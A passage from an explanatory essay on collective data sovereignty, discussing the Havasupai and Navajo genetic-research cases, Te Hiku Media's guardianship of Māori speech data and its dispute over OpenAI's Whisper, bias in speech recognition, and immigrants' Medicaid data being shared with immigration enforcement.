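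A more honest consent form would have prevented part of the harm. But even if every donor had read and signed a form that mentioned migration, the study would still have contradicted the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon. They base their sovereignty and their claim to be the canyon's guardians on that belief, according to The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*. A donor can accept the risk of such a finding for herself, but not for a neighbour who gave no blood. Removing her name from the sample doesn't protect the neighbour either, because the finding is about "the Havasupai". The papers on inbreeding and schizophrenia raise the same problem.

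### The Navajo moratorium

The Navajo Nation banned genetic research on its land in 2002, mainly because it had no rules for such research. This was a year before the Havasupai learned how researchers had used their blood samples. Claw, Dundas and colleagues (2021) report in *Perspectives on Genetic Research* that the responsible committee first consulted tribal leaders, traditional healers and Navajo people with scientific training. The ban was to last until the Nation had amended its research code.

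The Navajo Nation's moratorium on genetic research has lasted far longer than that suggests. Navajo Times' *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research* reported that leaders, researchers and even medicine men at a 2017 workshop more or less agreed on allowing the research. The next year, the Nation set up a working group to write a policy, but the pandemic halted its meetings. Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Health, Education and Human Services*, a resolution of November 2024, re-established the group and told it to continue until the Nation lifts the moratorium. The group had another meeting scheduled for March 2026.

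The same resolution includes a policy statement that the Nation owns any intellectual property or products from genetic research on Navajo people, or on plants and animals on its land, and decides when to share the data. The Nation has therefore moved from refusing outright to setting terms on which it might agree. Outside its territory, those terms would probably bind a researcher only if the researcher accepted them by contract.

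Refusing has meant missing out on potentially useful research. One of the researchers behind *Perspectives on Genetic Research* told the public radio station KNAU (2021) that she had worked with other tribes on how genetic variation affects which medicines and doses suit a patient, but that the moratorium kept her from doing so with the Navajo Nation.

It is also unclear how many Navajo people want the ban. Claw and colleagues surveyed 690 of them in 2018 and 2019, and 63% had never heard of it. Asked whether the Nation should lift it, 36% said yes, 18% said no and 46% were unsure. The team recruited largely at public meetings and by going from house to house, and the questions may have influenced opinions, so these figures don't measure what all Navajo people think. About 80% considered tribal oversight of research important, but someone can want the Nation to have the power to refuse research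 and still want it to lift the ban.

### The argument for a collective right

The two cases suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Data about one member of a people reveal something about other members.
2. Some harms from using the data fall on the people as a whole.
3. A self-governing people may decide which shared risks to take.

So a people may refuse to share such data on behalf of its members.

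The first premise is clearest for DNA. Siblings share about half of their DNA on average. Suppose 200 people in a tribe of 650 give blood, and a woman who doesn't has ten close relatives in the tribe. If the donors are chosen at random, the chance that none of her relatives is among them is roughly (450/650)^10, or 2.5%. Researchers will almost certainly have a close relative's DNA, whatever she decides. Language is similar, because a speech recogniser trained on 50 speakers can transcribe others who never consented. The premise is much weaker for, say, one person's taste in music.

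A study can harm a group even when every participant makes a good decision. Suppose a study pays each of its 200 volunteers $50, and its findings do $20 of harm to each of the tribe's 650 members through lost reputation and worse treatment. Each volunteer comes out $30 ahead and each of the other 450 members loses $20, so the tribe as a whole is $3,000 worse off. The loss would be the same even if every volunteer signed a perfect consent form. If the study also led to a medical treatment worth $10 to each member, the tribe would gain $3,500 overall, and a sensible council might approve it. The second premise is therefore a reason for someone to weigh the group's losses and gains together, rather than to refuse every study.

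Neither of these premises establishes who should do the weighing. Families share DNA too, and one brother's ancestry test can embarrass the rest, but few people think a family may forbid the test by majority vote. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Governments routinely decide on shared risks, such as whether to allow a mine upstream, and those decisions bind residents who voted the other way. If a people has a right to govern itself, it is hard to see why data should be an exception.

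But the conclusion is ambiguous, because a people might refuse in two ways. It might bar researchers from its land and decline to help them, or it might forbid its own members to share data. The argument supports the first much more easily. The Navajo moratorium is an example of the first, as it covers research conducted within the Nation's jurisdiction.

### A member who wants to share

The first two premises hold even when a member is willing to share, because her relatives did not agree and the group may still bear the harm. The third is harder to defend in that case, because even a legitimate government has only limited power over what people do with their own bodies and words.

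A woman with a rare disease who wants to join a drug trial in Phoenix has a great deal at stake, and the researchers can reduce the risk to her people by not naming the tribe in their results. A man who wants to sell a recording of a ceremony he learned as an apprentice received it from his teachers under rules about who may hear it. The people's claim over the recording is therefore stronger than its claim over the woman's blood samples. It has almost no claim over a member's complaint about the tribal council, because a council that could classify such complaints as community data would be able to silence its critics.

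The All of Us programme, run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), collects DNA and health records from volunteers across the country, including people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native. USET SPF (2023), which represents tribal nations in the South and East, argued that research on a tribal nation's citizens can affect the nation even if the individuals have consented, and asked for the community's consent as well. The programme replies in *Working with All of Us data* that it lacks the resources to track each participant's tribe, and that getting every tribe's approval before enrolment was not feasible.

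Tracking hundreds of tribes is difficult, but that doesn't show that the tribes lack authority. The stakes have also grown. According to NCUIH, an organisation for urban Indian health, the programme was to start taking proposals in 2026 from outside researchers, including private companies, to study participants' samples with identifying details removed. Removing those details protects individual volunteers, but it does little for the group if a company compares Native participants with everyone else and publishes the difference.

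### Who speaks for the group

Many peoples have no government that a state recognises. Native Hawaiians have no government with the federal status of a tribe's, yet *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples* reports that a proposal to map a Native Hawaiian genome met with protest. Members of a people share DNA and harms whether or not a state recognises their government. If the third premise required recognition, a state could abolish a people's authority over its data by withholding it. Carroll and colleagues hold that Indigenous peoples keep the right to decide who is sovereign and who belongs. The premise requires a decision-making process that members broadly accept, such as a council of elders or an elected chamber.

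Several bodies may claim to speak for the same people. One that few members accept can't give consent for the rest or, strictly speaking, refuse for them, so a developer can't settle the matter by dealing with whichever body is friendliest. When rival bodies with real support disagree, it is usually better to wait, because a developer that
waits unnecessarily can collect the recordings next year, while one that wrongly goes ahead may never be able to undo it.

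Membership rules may also leave the people they exclude subject to decisions about shared data that they had no vote on. Kahnawà:ke's dispute over "blood quantum," for example, was about who belonged. The argument for a people's authority over its members' shared risks is less convincing when it is used against relatives whom the people won't admit as members.

Moving away doesn't affect the first two premises. A Navajo woman who moves to Denver shares as much DNA with her cousins as she did at home, and USET SPF says that tribal nations count all their citizens, wherever they live. The third premise carries over to citizens who live elsewhere if they can still take part in the decision, and is weaker if they can't. This affects many people, since only 47% of Navajo people lived mainly on the Nation, according to census figures in *Perspectives on Genetic Research*. The survey found no significant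 difference between residents and others on whether to lift the moratorium, although only 102 respondents lived off the Nation. Legal power, however, depends on where people are. Under the Nation's research code, a Denver hospital doesn't need the Nation's permission to invite the woman into a study.

### Knowledge already published

Publication weakens the first premise most. Nobody can refuse to reveal what is already in a library, and a people that forbade everyone to read the Havasupai migration papers would be asking for something close to censorship. But using published material in a new way can cause new harm. An out-of-print monograph that describes a ceremony has perhaps a few dozen readers a year. A chatbot trained on it may repeat the description to anyone who asks, without the warnings that came with it.

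It also matters how the knowledge became public. A tribal government that puts a language course on its website has chosen to release it and can attach terms. But if an anthropologist printed a story against the teller's wishes, no one with authority over the story agreed to its release. Copyright law does not make this distinction. It usually protects the anthropologist for a term of years, and no one holds the rights after that.

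Institutions can do more than the law requires. Carroll and colleagues describe a 2019 Smithsonian directive that singles out sensitive digital material, including anything private to a particular clan or that a viewer needs certain knowledge to understand. Native News Online's *Indigenous Scholars Establish Guidelines for Governance of Indigenous Data in Scholarly Publishing* (2026) reports on new guidance for researchers and publishers from a team led by Lydia Jennings. Measures like these can slow further copying and discourage new uses, but they depend on an archive or publisher's willingness to comply.

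### Groups that are not peoples

Data about some disabled people or migrants can also put others in the same group at risk. A company that learns to recognise blindness from some blind users' typing can apply the method to blind people who never dealt with the company, and an insurer or employer might buy the results. One migrant's phone can reveal a route or safe house that others depend on. So the first two premises hold for these groups too, sometimes more strongly than for a large and prosperous Indigenous nation.

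Some communities have no government that can decide for all their members. Disabled people have organisations, but most disabled people don't belong to one. They may also disagree, since some will want their recordings published, as people in the StammerTalk project did, and others won't. Migrants in one city may come from forty countries and have little in common except how the authorities treat them. Carroll and colleagues make a similar distinction among Indigenous groups, saying that peoples and nations hold the rights, while an Indigenous health charity or business has no sovereignty of its own.

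An organisation of disabled people can still refuse on its own behalf. It can withhold its archive, tell its members not to take part, and write a licence for whatever they choose to contribute. But it has no authority to refuse for a disabled person who never joined. Developers have good reason to take its objections seriously, because they are evidence of harm to people who have no other way of being heard, but those objections don't settle the matter as a council's refusal is supposed to.

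Deaf people who sign are one of the cases in between. They have their own languages, schools and associations, some of them more than a century old. They could plausibly build a body that most signers would accept as representing their language, and few other groups are as close to having one.

Everyone else must rely on the state's privacy and anti-discrimination laws for protection from shared risks. Disabled citizens can at least vote for the people who write those laws, but most migrants can't. Migrants are also often hiding their data from the same state that would have to protect it.

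## The Māori broadcaster that refused to sell its recordings

The Havasupai had a strong claim to refuse, but the university held their blood samples. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, was in a better position because it held its own recordings and had engineers who could use them. It turned away the companies that wanted to profit from the recordings, but an American developer then released a Māori speech recogniser.

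### Ten days of recording

New Zealand's government suppressed te reo Māori, the Māori language, for decades. By 2024 about 71,000 people, 1.5% of the population, spoke it fluently or nearly so, according to *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni et al.), a paper that staff of the broadcaster Te Hiku presented that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Since the 1990s Te Hiku has broadcast interviews with elders who are native speakers, mainly so that listeners can hear how they talk.

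By 2017 the station had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. No large company offered software that could do it. In the talk *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, the station's head of technology said this was because companies did not yet see an economic opportunity in the language (Mahelona, 2022).

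To build a speech recogniser, Te Hiku needed recordings matched with their exact words. In 2018 it asked the public for them, and in ten days about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). Duncan and colleagues put the total at nearly 400 hours. Te Hiku built its first Māori recogniser by using the recordings to adapt an open-source model from the non-profit Mozilla Foundation.

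Te Hiku promised contributors that it would look after the recordings as *kaitiaki*, or guardians, and told them "you still own your audio". Caleb Moses, a data scientist who joined the project, said that only a Māori organisation could have collected so much audio. He may be right, but his claim is untested because nobody ran the same campaign under a technology company's name.

### Why it turned buyers down

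Te Hiku turned down several companies that offered to commercialise the data. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Context that the communities the data came from should decide whether anyone uses it, and for what. In his view it was "up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori".

The 2018 promise was another reason to refuse. Te Hiku held the recordings on others' behalf, as a guardian rather than an owner, so it could hardly have sold them without going back to the people who made them, however good the offer or the company.

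The station also argues in its licences that many Māori lack the resources to benefit from things that are free to everyone. If Te Hiku had put all 310 hours online, a company with hundreds of engineers could have built a product from the recordings, but a Māori-language school without any engineers could only have listened to them.

A sceptic could object that Te Hiku took Mozilla's free model and gave nothing comparable back. The economic argument is a good reply when the people asking for data work for a large company, but it is less convincing when they are, say, two volunteers building a speech recogniser for another Polynesian language. Te Hiku treats the two differently. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) gives priority to requests from Indigenous communities and those who support them, and Jones told Context that the station was discussing sharing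 its technology with other Indigenous groups.

### What the kaitiakitanga licence allows and forbids

Te Hiku has written several versions of its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence, including versions for the transcription tool Kaituhi, the pronunciation app Rongo, and Papa Reo, a service that processes speech sent by other people's software. These three set terms for using the tools and don't give anyone the 2018 recordings.

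Under its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku Media remains the guardian of the service, whoever uses it. The license also bars certain uses, which Kukutai (2024) lists in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* as surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora (collections of language data), mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles. Anyone who wants access must first sign a legally binding agreement not to do these things.

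A different clause covers what users send in. If a tribe has Papa Reo transcribe a funeral speech, the tribe remains its guardian. The tribe may let Te Hiku use the speech to improve the service if the customs attached to the speech (its *tikanga*) permit that.

The Rongo app processes a learner's voice on the learner's own phone, so Te Hiku Media receives nothing unless the learner chooses to share a recording. If the learner shares one, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of the recording and of the scores the app gave it. Te Hiku may then use them to improve its models, but only for purposes that fit the licence's values and help to revive, preserve or promote the Māori language.

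If the transcription service's licence didn't ban building corpora, a company wouldn't need Te Hiku's recordings. It could collect 5,000 hours of Māori radio, have Papa Reo transcribe them, and train its own recogniser on the results. Developers do this routinely with other models. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) names two speech recognisers whose makers trained them on transcripts produced by OpenAI's Whisper.

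The ban can also hinder Māori groups. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* prohibits any attempt to use Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models. Read literally, this would stop a tribe from transcribing its own archive with Kaituhi and then training its own recogniser on the transcripts, even though the tribe is still the archive's guardian. To do so, the tribe would have to ask Te Hiku for permission.

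### Whether anyone could enforce it

The licence is strongest against someone who has signed the agreement. Te Hiku can cut off that user's access and could sue for breach of contract. It would first have to discover the breach, which is hard if the user has trained a model on ordinary-looking transcripts. A court would then have to interpret the licence's vaguer terms, such as consistency with Māori data sovereignty principles. The licence is also a self-described "living license" that will change, so the parties might disagree about which version applies, although Te Hiku publishes the history of its changes. No court appears to have ruled on any of these questions.

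Copyright might help against a company that never signed if the company copied particular recordings, but copyright doesn't protect a language. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. She concludes that the best defence may be Māori communities themselves. Guidelines from the University of Waikato (2024) also find gaps in the protection of Māori data and call for changes to intellectual property law.

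The licence has had some influence without court enforcement. A government innovation lab in New Zealand adopted it, with Te Hiku's permission, as the default for cultural content made at the lab. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, the lab puts the licence wording inside each image, report or video so that people don't lose track of the conditions. This works for people who intend to follow the conditions but might not otherwise know them.

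### OpenAI's Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on audio that included 1,381 hours of Māori from the web. That was more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in ten days, but only 0.2% of Whisper's training audio. OpenAI hadn't needed Te Hiku's recordings, and it would have lost very little by leaving Māori out.

Te Hiku staff responded in the post *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they asked where the developers of such models got their Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to make something from it and release the result as open source. OpenAI didn't respond to Context's request for comment.

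The dispute moved to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In mmitchell's discussion *Māori language governance & removal*, a user asked for someone to work with Māori on how their data could be used, and to retrain Whisper without that data. Another participant replied that only OpenAI could retrain the models, because it had released them but not the dataset.

He suggested a workaround. Before Whisper transcribes a clip, it predicts a marker for the language, and a developer can set the probability of the Māori marker to zero. The model will then never label or transcribe speech as Māori. But its parameters stay unchanged, and anyone with a copy of the model can undo the workaround with a line of code. Mahelona joined the discussion to say that Te Hiku wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, and wasn't asking for access to it.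 Without the dataset, outsiders can't check whether it includes Te Hiku's broadcasts.

Te Hiku's engineers also fine-tuned Whisper, training it further on a smaller set of their own Māori and New Zealand English data. According to Best of AI's summary of the post, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, the fine-tuned model made far fewer errors, added punctuation and followed the speakers' words more closely. Te Hiku said it still wouldn't use such a model in its products, because of how OpenAI had obtained the data and the harm such practices could do to Indigenous languages.

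The experiment supports both sides of the argument about refusal. Training on Te Hiku's recordings evidently improved Whisper in ways that web data hadn't, so the recordings were worth withholding. But the station passed up a quick way to improve its tools that others were free to use. *Whisper Small Maori*, available on Hugging Face, is a version of one of the smaller Whisper models, fine-tuned on a public dataset. Making it required nobody's permission, though it still got about 30% of words wrong.

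### Testing the recogniser on elders' speech

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of words the speaker said, S is the number the software replaced with other words, D is the number it left out, and I is the number it added. One wrong word and one missing word in a ten-word sentence give an error rate of 20%. In Māori, a wrong vowel length is enough to make a word wrong, since *keke* means "cake" and *kēkē* means "armpit".

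Duncan and colleagues wanted a better test than FLEURS, a widely used set of recordings of people reading aloud sentences translated from Wikipedia. The Māori part seemed to have only four speakers, and the team thought two of them pronounced the language poorly. The translator had also described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, a word for things that are physically or emotionally heavy.

The team's own benchmark, Te Taumata, has 37 speakers and about ten and a half hours of speech, mostly from interviews and conversations. It includes four native speakers born before 1930, younger speakers, people switching between Māori and English at meetings, and speakers of New Zealand English. The team scored each group separately because it cared most about the oldest speakers, whose way of speaking it hopes learners will pick up. It accepted slightly worse results for some other groups when a new version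 of the recogniser did better on the elders.

The word error rate of Te Hiku's speech recognition system fell from 27% in the first version to 10% in the version in the paper. By then the team had replaced the Mozilla-based model with a bilingual one trained from scratch on its own data. The new model had 120 million parameters, about a thirteenth as many as the largest Whisper models.

The paper also compares Te Hiku's models with Whisper and with a recogniser from Meta, but the test favours Te Hiku's models. The benchmark comes from the same archive as much of the training data, and the same experts set the spelling rules for both. A rival model that recognised every word correctly but wrote numbers differently could lose points. As Te Hiku's recogniser got better at transcribing the elders' speech, it got steadily worse on FLEURS. The team's explanation, that FLEURS contains no speech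 like theirs, is plausible, but the model may also have become specialised in Te Hiku's kind of recording. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the station withholds the benchmark to protect the community's sovereignty over it. People who work on Māori speech recognition can ask to collaborate.

Later evidence doesn't settle which recogniser is best. The newest Whisper model in the 2024 comparison, large-v3, is still widely used, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* calls Whisper the default open recogniser as of September 2026. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tested large-v3, but not Te Hiku's model, on recordings that mixed English, Cantonese, Taishanese and te reo Māori. Large-v3's overall error rate was 12.1%, but some Whisper configurations did badly at detecting and transcribing the non-English parts.

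Te Hiku reports 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. NVIDIA makes the chips and software toolkit that Te Hiku used, so it had a reason to publicise good results. Reports in May 2026 still gave the same figures.

### A voice for one dialect

At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and his master's student Kingsley Eng built a system that reads text aloud in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Keegan told 1News that existing AI tools produce "colonised" versions of the language (*What is real?*, 2025).

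The voice belongs to Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher who agreed to the project and was paid. She recorded passages from books, then lists of sentences and rare words, which came to 7 hours and 45 minutes after editing. Developers often want hundreds of hours for such a system. Eng made up for the shortage by giving the software rules for how Māori spelling maps to sounds, so it didn't have to learn them from the recordings. He chose an open-source model that can run offline on an ordinary computer.

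The system's word error rate was 6.78%. Keegan and Eng also played real and synthetic clips to 68 fluent speakers, who told them apart 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the result would match listeners recognising 30% of the clips and guessing at the rest. Some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives.

Keegan says the voice is Katipa's under ordinary intellectual property law. From a Māori point of view, it also came to her from her ancestors and belongs to the collective, so he has not released the model publicly. As of May 2026, he was discussing with Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, how they could become the model's guardians in place of the university. He hopes other tribes will use the same method for their own dialects.

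Google helped pay for the voice project. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026) reports that the company offered Keegan the money without his asking, and that he at first suspected a hoax. The grant had no conditions and gave Google no share in the voice. So a group can withhold its data from a company and still accept its money, if the company is willing to fund something it won't own.

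### What Te Hiku's refusal achieved

Te Hiku kept control of its recordings, so it can still choose whom to work with and on what terms. The University of Auckland's *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost* (2025) describes a pronunciation tool that the university's researchers are developing with the station. The public broadcaster RNZ announced conditions for archive recordings that Te Hiku would transcribe, including a ban on rebroadcast or reuse beyond what had been agreed. Such promises would offer little protection if several companies already had copies of the station's archive.

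Refusal is harder to credit for the tools and skills, because Te Hiku could have sold a copy of the recordings, kept the originals and built the same recogniser. An unusual archive, capable engineers and public money contributed more to the tools. Mahelona put the station's funding at $15 million by 2022, far more than most communities that turn a company away can spend on an alternative. Refusing did protect the trust that had brought in the recordings, and Te Hiku would need that trust to ask for more.

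Te Hiku's refusal didn't keep the language out of other companies' products. Chatbots from several large companies now write fluent Māori, learned from text that developers collected without asking. Te Hiku also can't speak for every Māori organisation. In July, Tukaki (2026) reported in *#tereo* that Google had worked with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, to improve how Google Maps pronounces Māori place names. According to Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*, the commission will at first be the guardian of the Māori word list, with a wider group of custodians to follow. Jones wanted Māori to decide whether Siri should speak their language, but he and the commission could reasonably give different answers.

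Local control is also much harder for large language models than for speech. A University of Waikato report on Māori language models notes that Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 chips costing $25,000 to $30,000 each, or at least $400 million in total. The Waikato researchers did most of their experiments on graphics cards made for home computers. They could adapt models that others had trained, but they couldn't train one from scratch. A tribe that wants its own chatbot may therefore have to start with a company's model, trained on whatever Māori text the company took.

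Even the smaller tools cost money to run. The state's grant for Papa Reo covers seven years from 2020. A company in Wellington donated a year of hosting and computing power for the Waikato voice, and after that someone will have to pay for the server.

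## Whether sharing data helps a group, and whether it owes the data

Most groups have neither Te Hiku Media's engineers nor its public money, so they depend on software that someone else builds. Developers can argue that these groups should share their data for their own benefit, because software makes more errors for groups missing from the data and those errors do harm.

### Evidence from speech recognition

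There is good evidence that some groups suffer more errors. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish English and standard southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese English and mainstream US English. A typical minority accent would show a smaller gap, because they chose the worst one in each set. The gap narrowed significantly over the years in only two of the eight sets, and a new generation of recognisers sometimes did far worse on a minority accent than the previous one, by as much as 65 points.

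Other tests find gaps by race. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared nine models, and all of them had their highest error rate on Black speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested speech recognisers from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. On average, the recognisers got 15% of words wrong for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for speakers from the Yakama, a Native nation in Washington State, and 23% for Chicanx speakers.

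These tests measure the gaps but don't show what causes them. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) attributes them mainly to unbalanced training data, and Te Hiku's experiment with Whisper fits that explanation, since training on the station's recordings cut the model's errors in Māori. But the developer's other choices also matter. Amazon's recogniser got a smaller share of words wrong for Chicanx speakers (13%) than Apple's did for white speakers (14%). In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, a large version of Whisper did worse on Indian accents than a small one because it added words that nobody had said.

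Any improvement may also be temporary. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English speech in the developers' own reports on these recognisers, and only 12 took any account of accents. A developer that never tests on an accent may not notice when its next version gets worse at recognising it. A community with few recordings to spare might therefore gain more by supplying them as a test set, in return for a promise to use it before every release, than by adding them to the training data.

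### Systems that harm by being accurate

Errors in captions and dictation do harm, but some systems hurt people when they work correctly, as when police software matches a protester's face to the right name.

*Terms of inclusion* (Hoffmann, 2020) criticises companies for treating evidence of bias as a reason to include more people. After researchers showed in 2018 that facial recognition worked worse on darker skin, Microsoft announced improvements to its system and IBM released a large collection of faces balanced by skin tone, gender and age. In another case, low-paid workers secretly photographed homeless people and students to make a facial recognition dataset more diverse. Hoffmann complains of "a near total absence of the word 'no'" in such discussions, with companies asking how to make facial recognition work on everyone without asking whether to build it.

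She also recalls that governments have used good records to harm the people in them. The United States used special censuses of the Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee peoples to prepare to force them west of the Mississippi, and officials later used census data to help intern Japanese Americans. Missing a family made the census less accurate but probably made that family safer.

Hoffmann describes inclusion as an implicit threat. People can accept the company's terms, including its authority to decide who counts, or they can withdraw and go unrecognised. If they accept, the company gets good publicity and more detailed data, which it can sell or use for marketing.

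She chose her examples to provoke and doesn't present them as representative. They show that inclusion can hurt a group, but not how often it does. They also don't show that a Vietnamese speaker who wants to dictate a text message is better off with a recogniser that mishears her. And withdrawing data may only leave the police with a less accurate system, as could have happened with the Flickr photographs IBM used.

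### A system that looks for 100 people

Suppose an agency is looking for 100 people in a group of 10,000 and will use its software on the whole group whatever the group decides. The group can only choose whether to supply data that would make the software more accurate.

| | Without the group's data | With the group's data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 50 | 90 |
| People it looks for but misses | 50 | 10 |
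| False flags | 300 | 100 |

The developer could truthfully report a large improvement, because total mistakes fall from 350 to 110 and the share of flags that are correct rises from 14% to 47%.

To see whether the group is better off, let c be the harm that a correct flag does to the person flagged, and f the harm of a false one. Sharing lowers the total harm if

90c + 100f < 50c + 300f

which simplifies to f > c/5. The data add 40 correct flags and remove 200 false ones, so sharing helps only if a false flag does more than a fifth of the harm of a correct one.

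Suppose a correct flag leads to deportation, counted as 30 units of harm. If a false flag means half an hour at a checkpoint, counted as 1 unit, sharing raises the total harm from 1,800 to 2,800. If it means weeks in detention before anyone notices the mistake, counted as 10 units, sharing lowers the total from 4,500 to 3,700. When a correct flag benefits the person, as in screening for a treatable cancer, the harm of a correct flag, c, is negative, and sharing helps both by increasing correct flags and by reducing false ones.

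Even when sharing lowers the total harm, some members are worse off. For the 9,900 people the agency isn't looking for, sharing cuts the chance of a false flag from about 3% to 1%. For the other 100, it raises the chance of a correct flag from 50% to 90%. If everyone voted in their own interest, sharing would win 99 to 1, even in the version where it raises the total harm. Members who don't know which group they will end up in, such as people whose visas might lapse, have more reason to care about the total.

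The calculation leaves out some things that could change the answer. If the 100 had assaulted other members of the group, those members would have good reason to want them found. An agency might also abandon software that is wrong six times out of seven, in which case withholding the data would prevent all of the harm. And if it keeps the accurate version, its staff will have 190 flags to follow up instead of 350, so they may have time to search another group.

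### Immigrants who left Medicaid

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, used to promise that it wouldn't use people's immigration status for enforcement. *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, describes how that changed. In June 2025 it emerged that the Trump administration had given immigration officials the data of millions of noncitizens on Medicaid. In July CMS agreed to let selected employees of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) look up enrollees' names, addresses and other details. KFF describes direct access to a database and mentions no AI tool, but the enrollees' problem was much like the one in the example, because an agency was looking for some of them and their data could help it.

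In August a federal court temporarily blocked the sharing in the 20 states that had sued. It found that giving immigration officials such data was not categorically unlawful, but that the government had not reached its decision through a reasoned process. The court loosened its order in December. As of January 2026, the order protected people in only 22 states. In those states, CMS could give ICE basic details, such as addresses and phone numbers, of people who were not lawfully in the country, but it could not share health records or anything about citizens and lawful residents. If CMS couldn't separate the permitted records from the rest, it had to withhold them all.

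Separating the records may be impossible. The version of the data available to researchers has no marker for undocumented immigrants. The nearest category, people eligible only for emergency care, also includes lawful immigrants, such as green card holders in a five-year waiting period. A search by that category would return these lawful immigrants along with some of the people ICE wanted.

Many immigrants stayed away from public programmes. In an autumn 2025 survey by KFF and The New York Times (KFF, 2025), 46% of immigrant adults who were probably undocumented had avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care in the past year so as not to draw attention to their own or a relative's immigration status, up from 27% in 2023. For the same reason, 42% had left such a programme since January 2025. Among all immigrant adults, 12% had avoided applying and 11% had left a programme.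 The survey doesn't show how many people left Medicaid, because its questions covered several kinds of help.

California's enrolment figures give a better idea because the state had opened Medi-Cal, its version of Medicaid, to low-income residents whatever their immigration status. UCLA LPPI's *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California* examines adults covered by that expansion, most of them undocumented. Their enrolment fell by about 70,000 in the second half of 2025. It would have fallen by 33,400 if it had followed the trend in the rest of Medi-Cal, and ICE arrests could explain at most another 13,700. UCLA LPPI calls the remaining 22,900, about a third of the drop, consistent with people staying away out of fear.

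Fear is only one possible explanation for that third. UCLA LPPI also mentions seasonal patterns, rising wages and the governor's proposal in May 2025 to freeze enrolment for undocumented adults. KFF Health News' *Medi-Cal Immigrant Enrollment Is Dropping. Researchers Point to Trump's Policies* gives a higher figure, with almost 100,000 immigrants without legal status leaving between June and December. A state spokesperson attributed the decline mostly to eligibility checks restarted after the pandemic, but two researchers pointed out that California had fully resumed those checks by mid-2024. Enrolment held steady in a programme in Oxnard that serves mostly Indigenous Mexican farmworkers. Its manager said an immediate need for care often outweighed people's worries.

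The numbers from 2026 are poor evidence of refusal. On 1 January California stopped enrolling undocumented adults in Medi-Cal and barred former members from re-enrolling. Public Health Watch found that over the next two months more than 86,000 immigrants without legal status left the program or were denied coverage, but that figure includes people the state turned away, who hadn't refused anything.

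The freeze also made earlier refusals harder to undo. An undocumented adult who left in September to keep a new address out of the records could not re-enrol in January. Leaving also did not erase the address CMS already had.

Losing coverage can be dangerous. In KFF's survey, 29% of immigrant adults had skipped or postponed care in the past year. Of those, 36% said their health got worse as a result, 63% blamed cost or lack of insurance, and 19% blamed immigration worries. These reasons can overlap, since someone who drops insurance out of fear may later skip care because of the cost. Dropping coverage might be a reasonable risk for a healthy person who has just moved, but it seems a bad one for a diabetic who has lived at the same address for ten years.

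### Fair play

People might owe their data to others even when sharing does nothing for them. One argument rests on the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's 1955 principle of fair play, under which those who benefit from a joint effort should do their share of the work. Suppose a man who stutters uses a speech recogniser that understands him because hundreds of other people who stutter recorded themselves. If he refuses to record himself, he seems to be taking advantage of them.

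Robert Nozick made the classic objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. You enjoyed listening from your window but never agreed to take part, and Nozick denied that you must give up a day when your turn comes. Defenders of fair play usually reply that the principle covers only people who willingly accept a benefit. On that view, the man who stutters might owe something if he looked for the recogniser, but not if it came with his phone.

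The principle fits volunteer projects much better than most commercial ones. OpenAI gathered Whisper's training audio from the web, largely without asking the speakers, so the speakers weren't doing their share in the expectation that others would do the same. And a customer who pays for a product has already given something in return.

People can also do their fair share without all giving the same thing. Supplying a labelled recording is much riskier for a nonbinary speaker than for most men. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that people could contribute to a queer speech project by labelling recordings or helping to organise it. Someone who did either would be doing their part without supplying their voice.

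### Sharing for other people's sake

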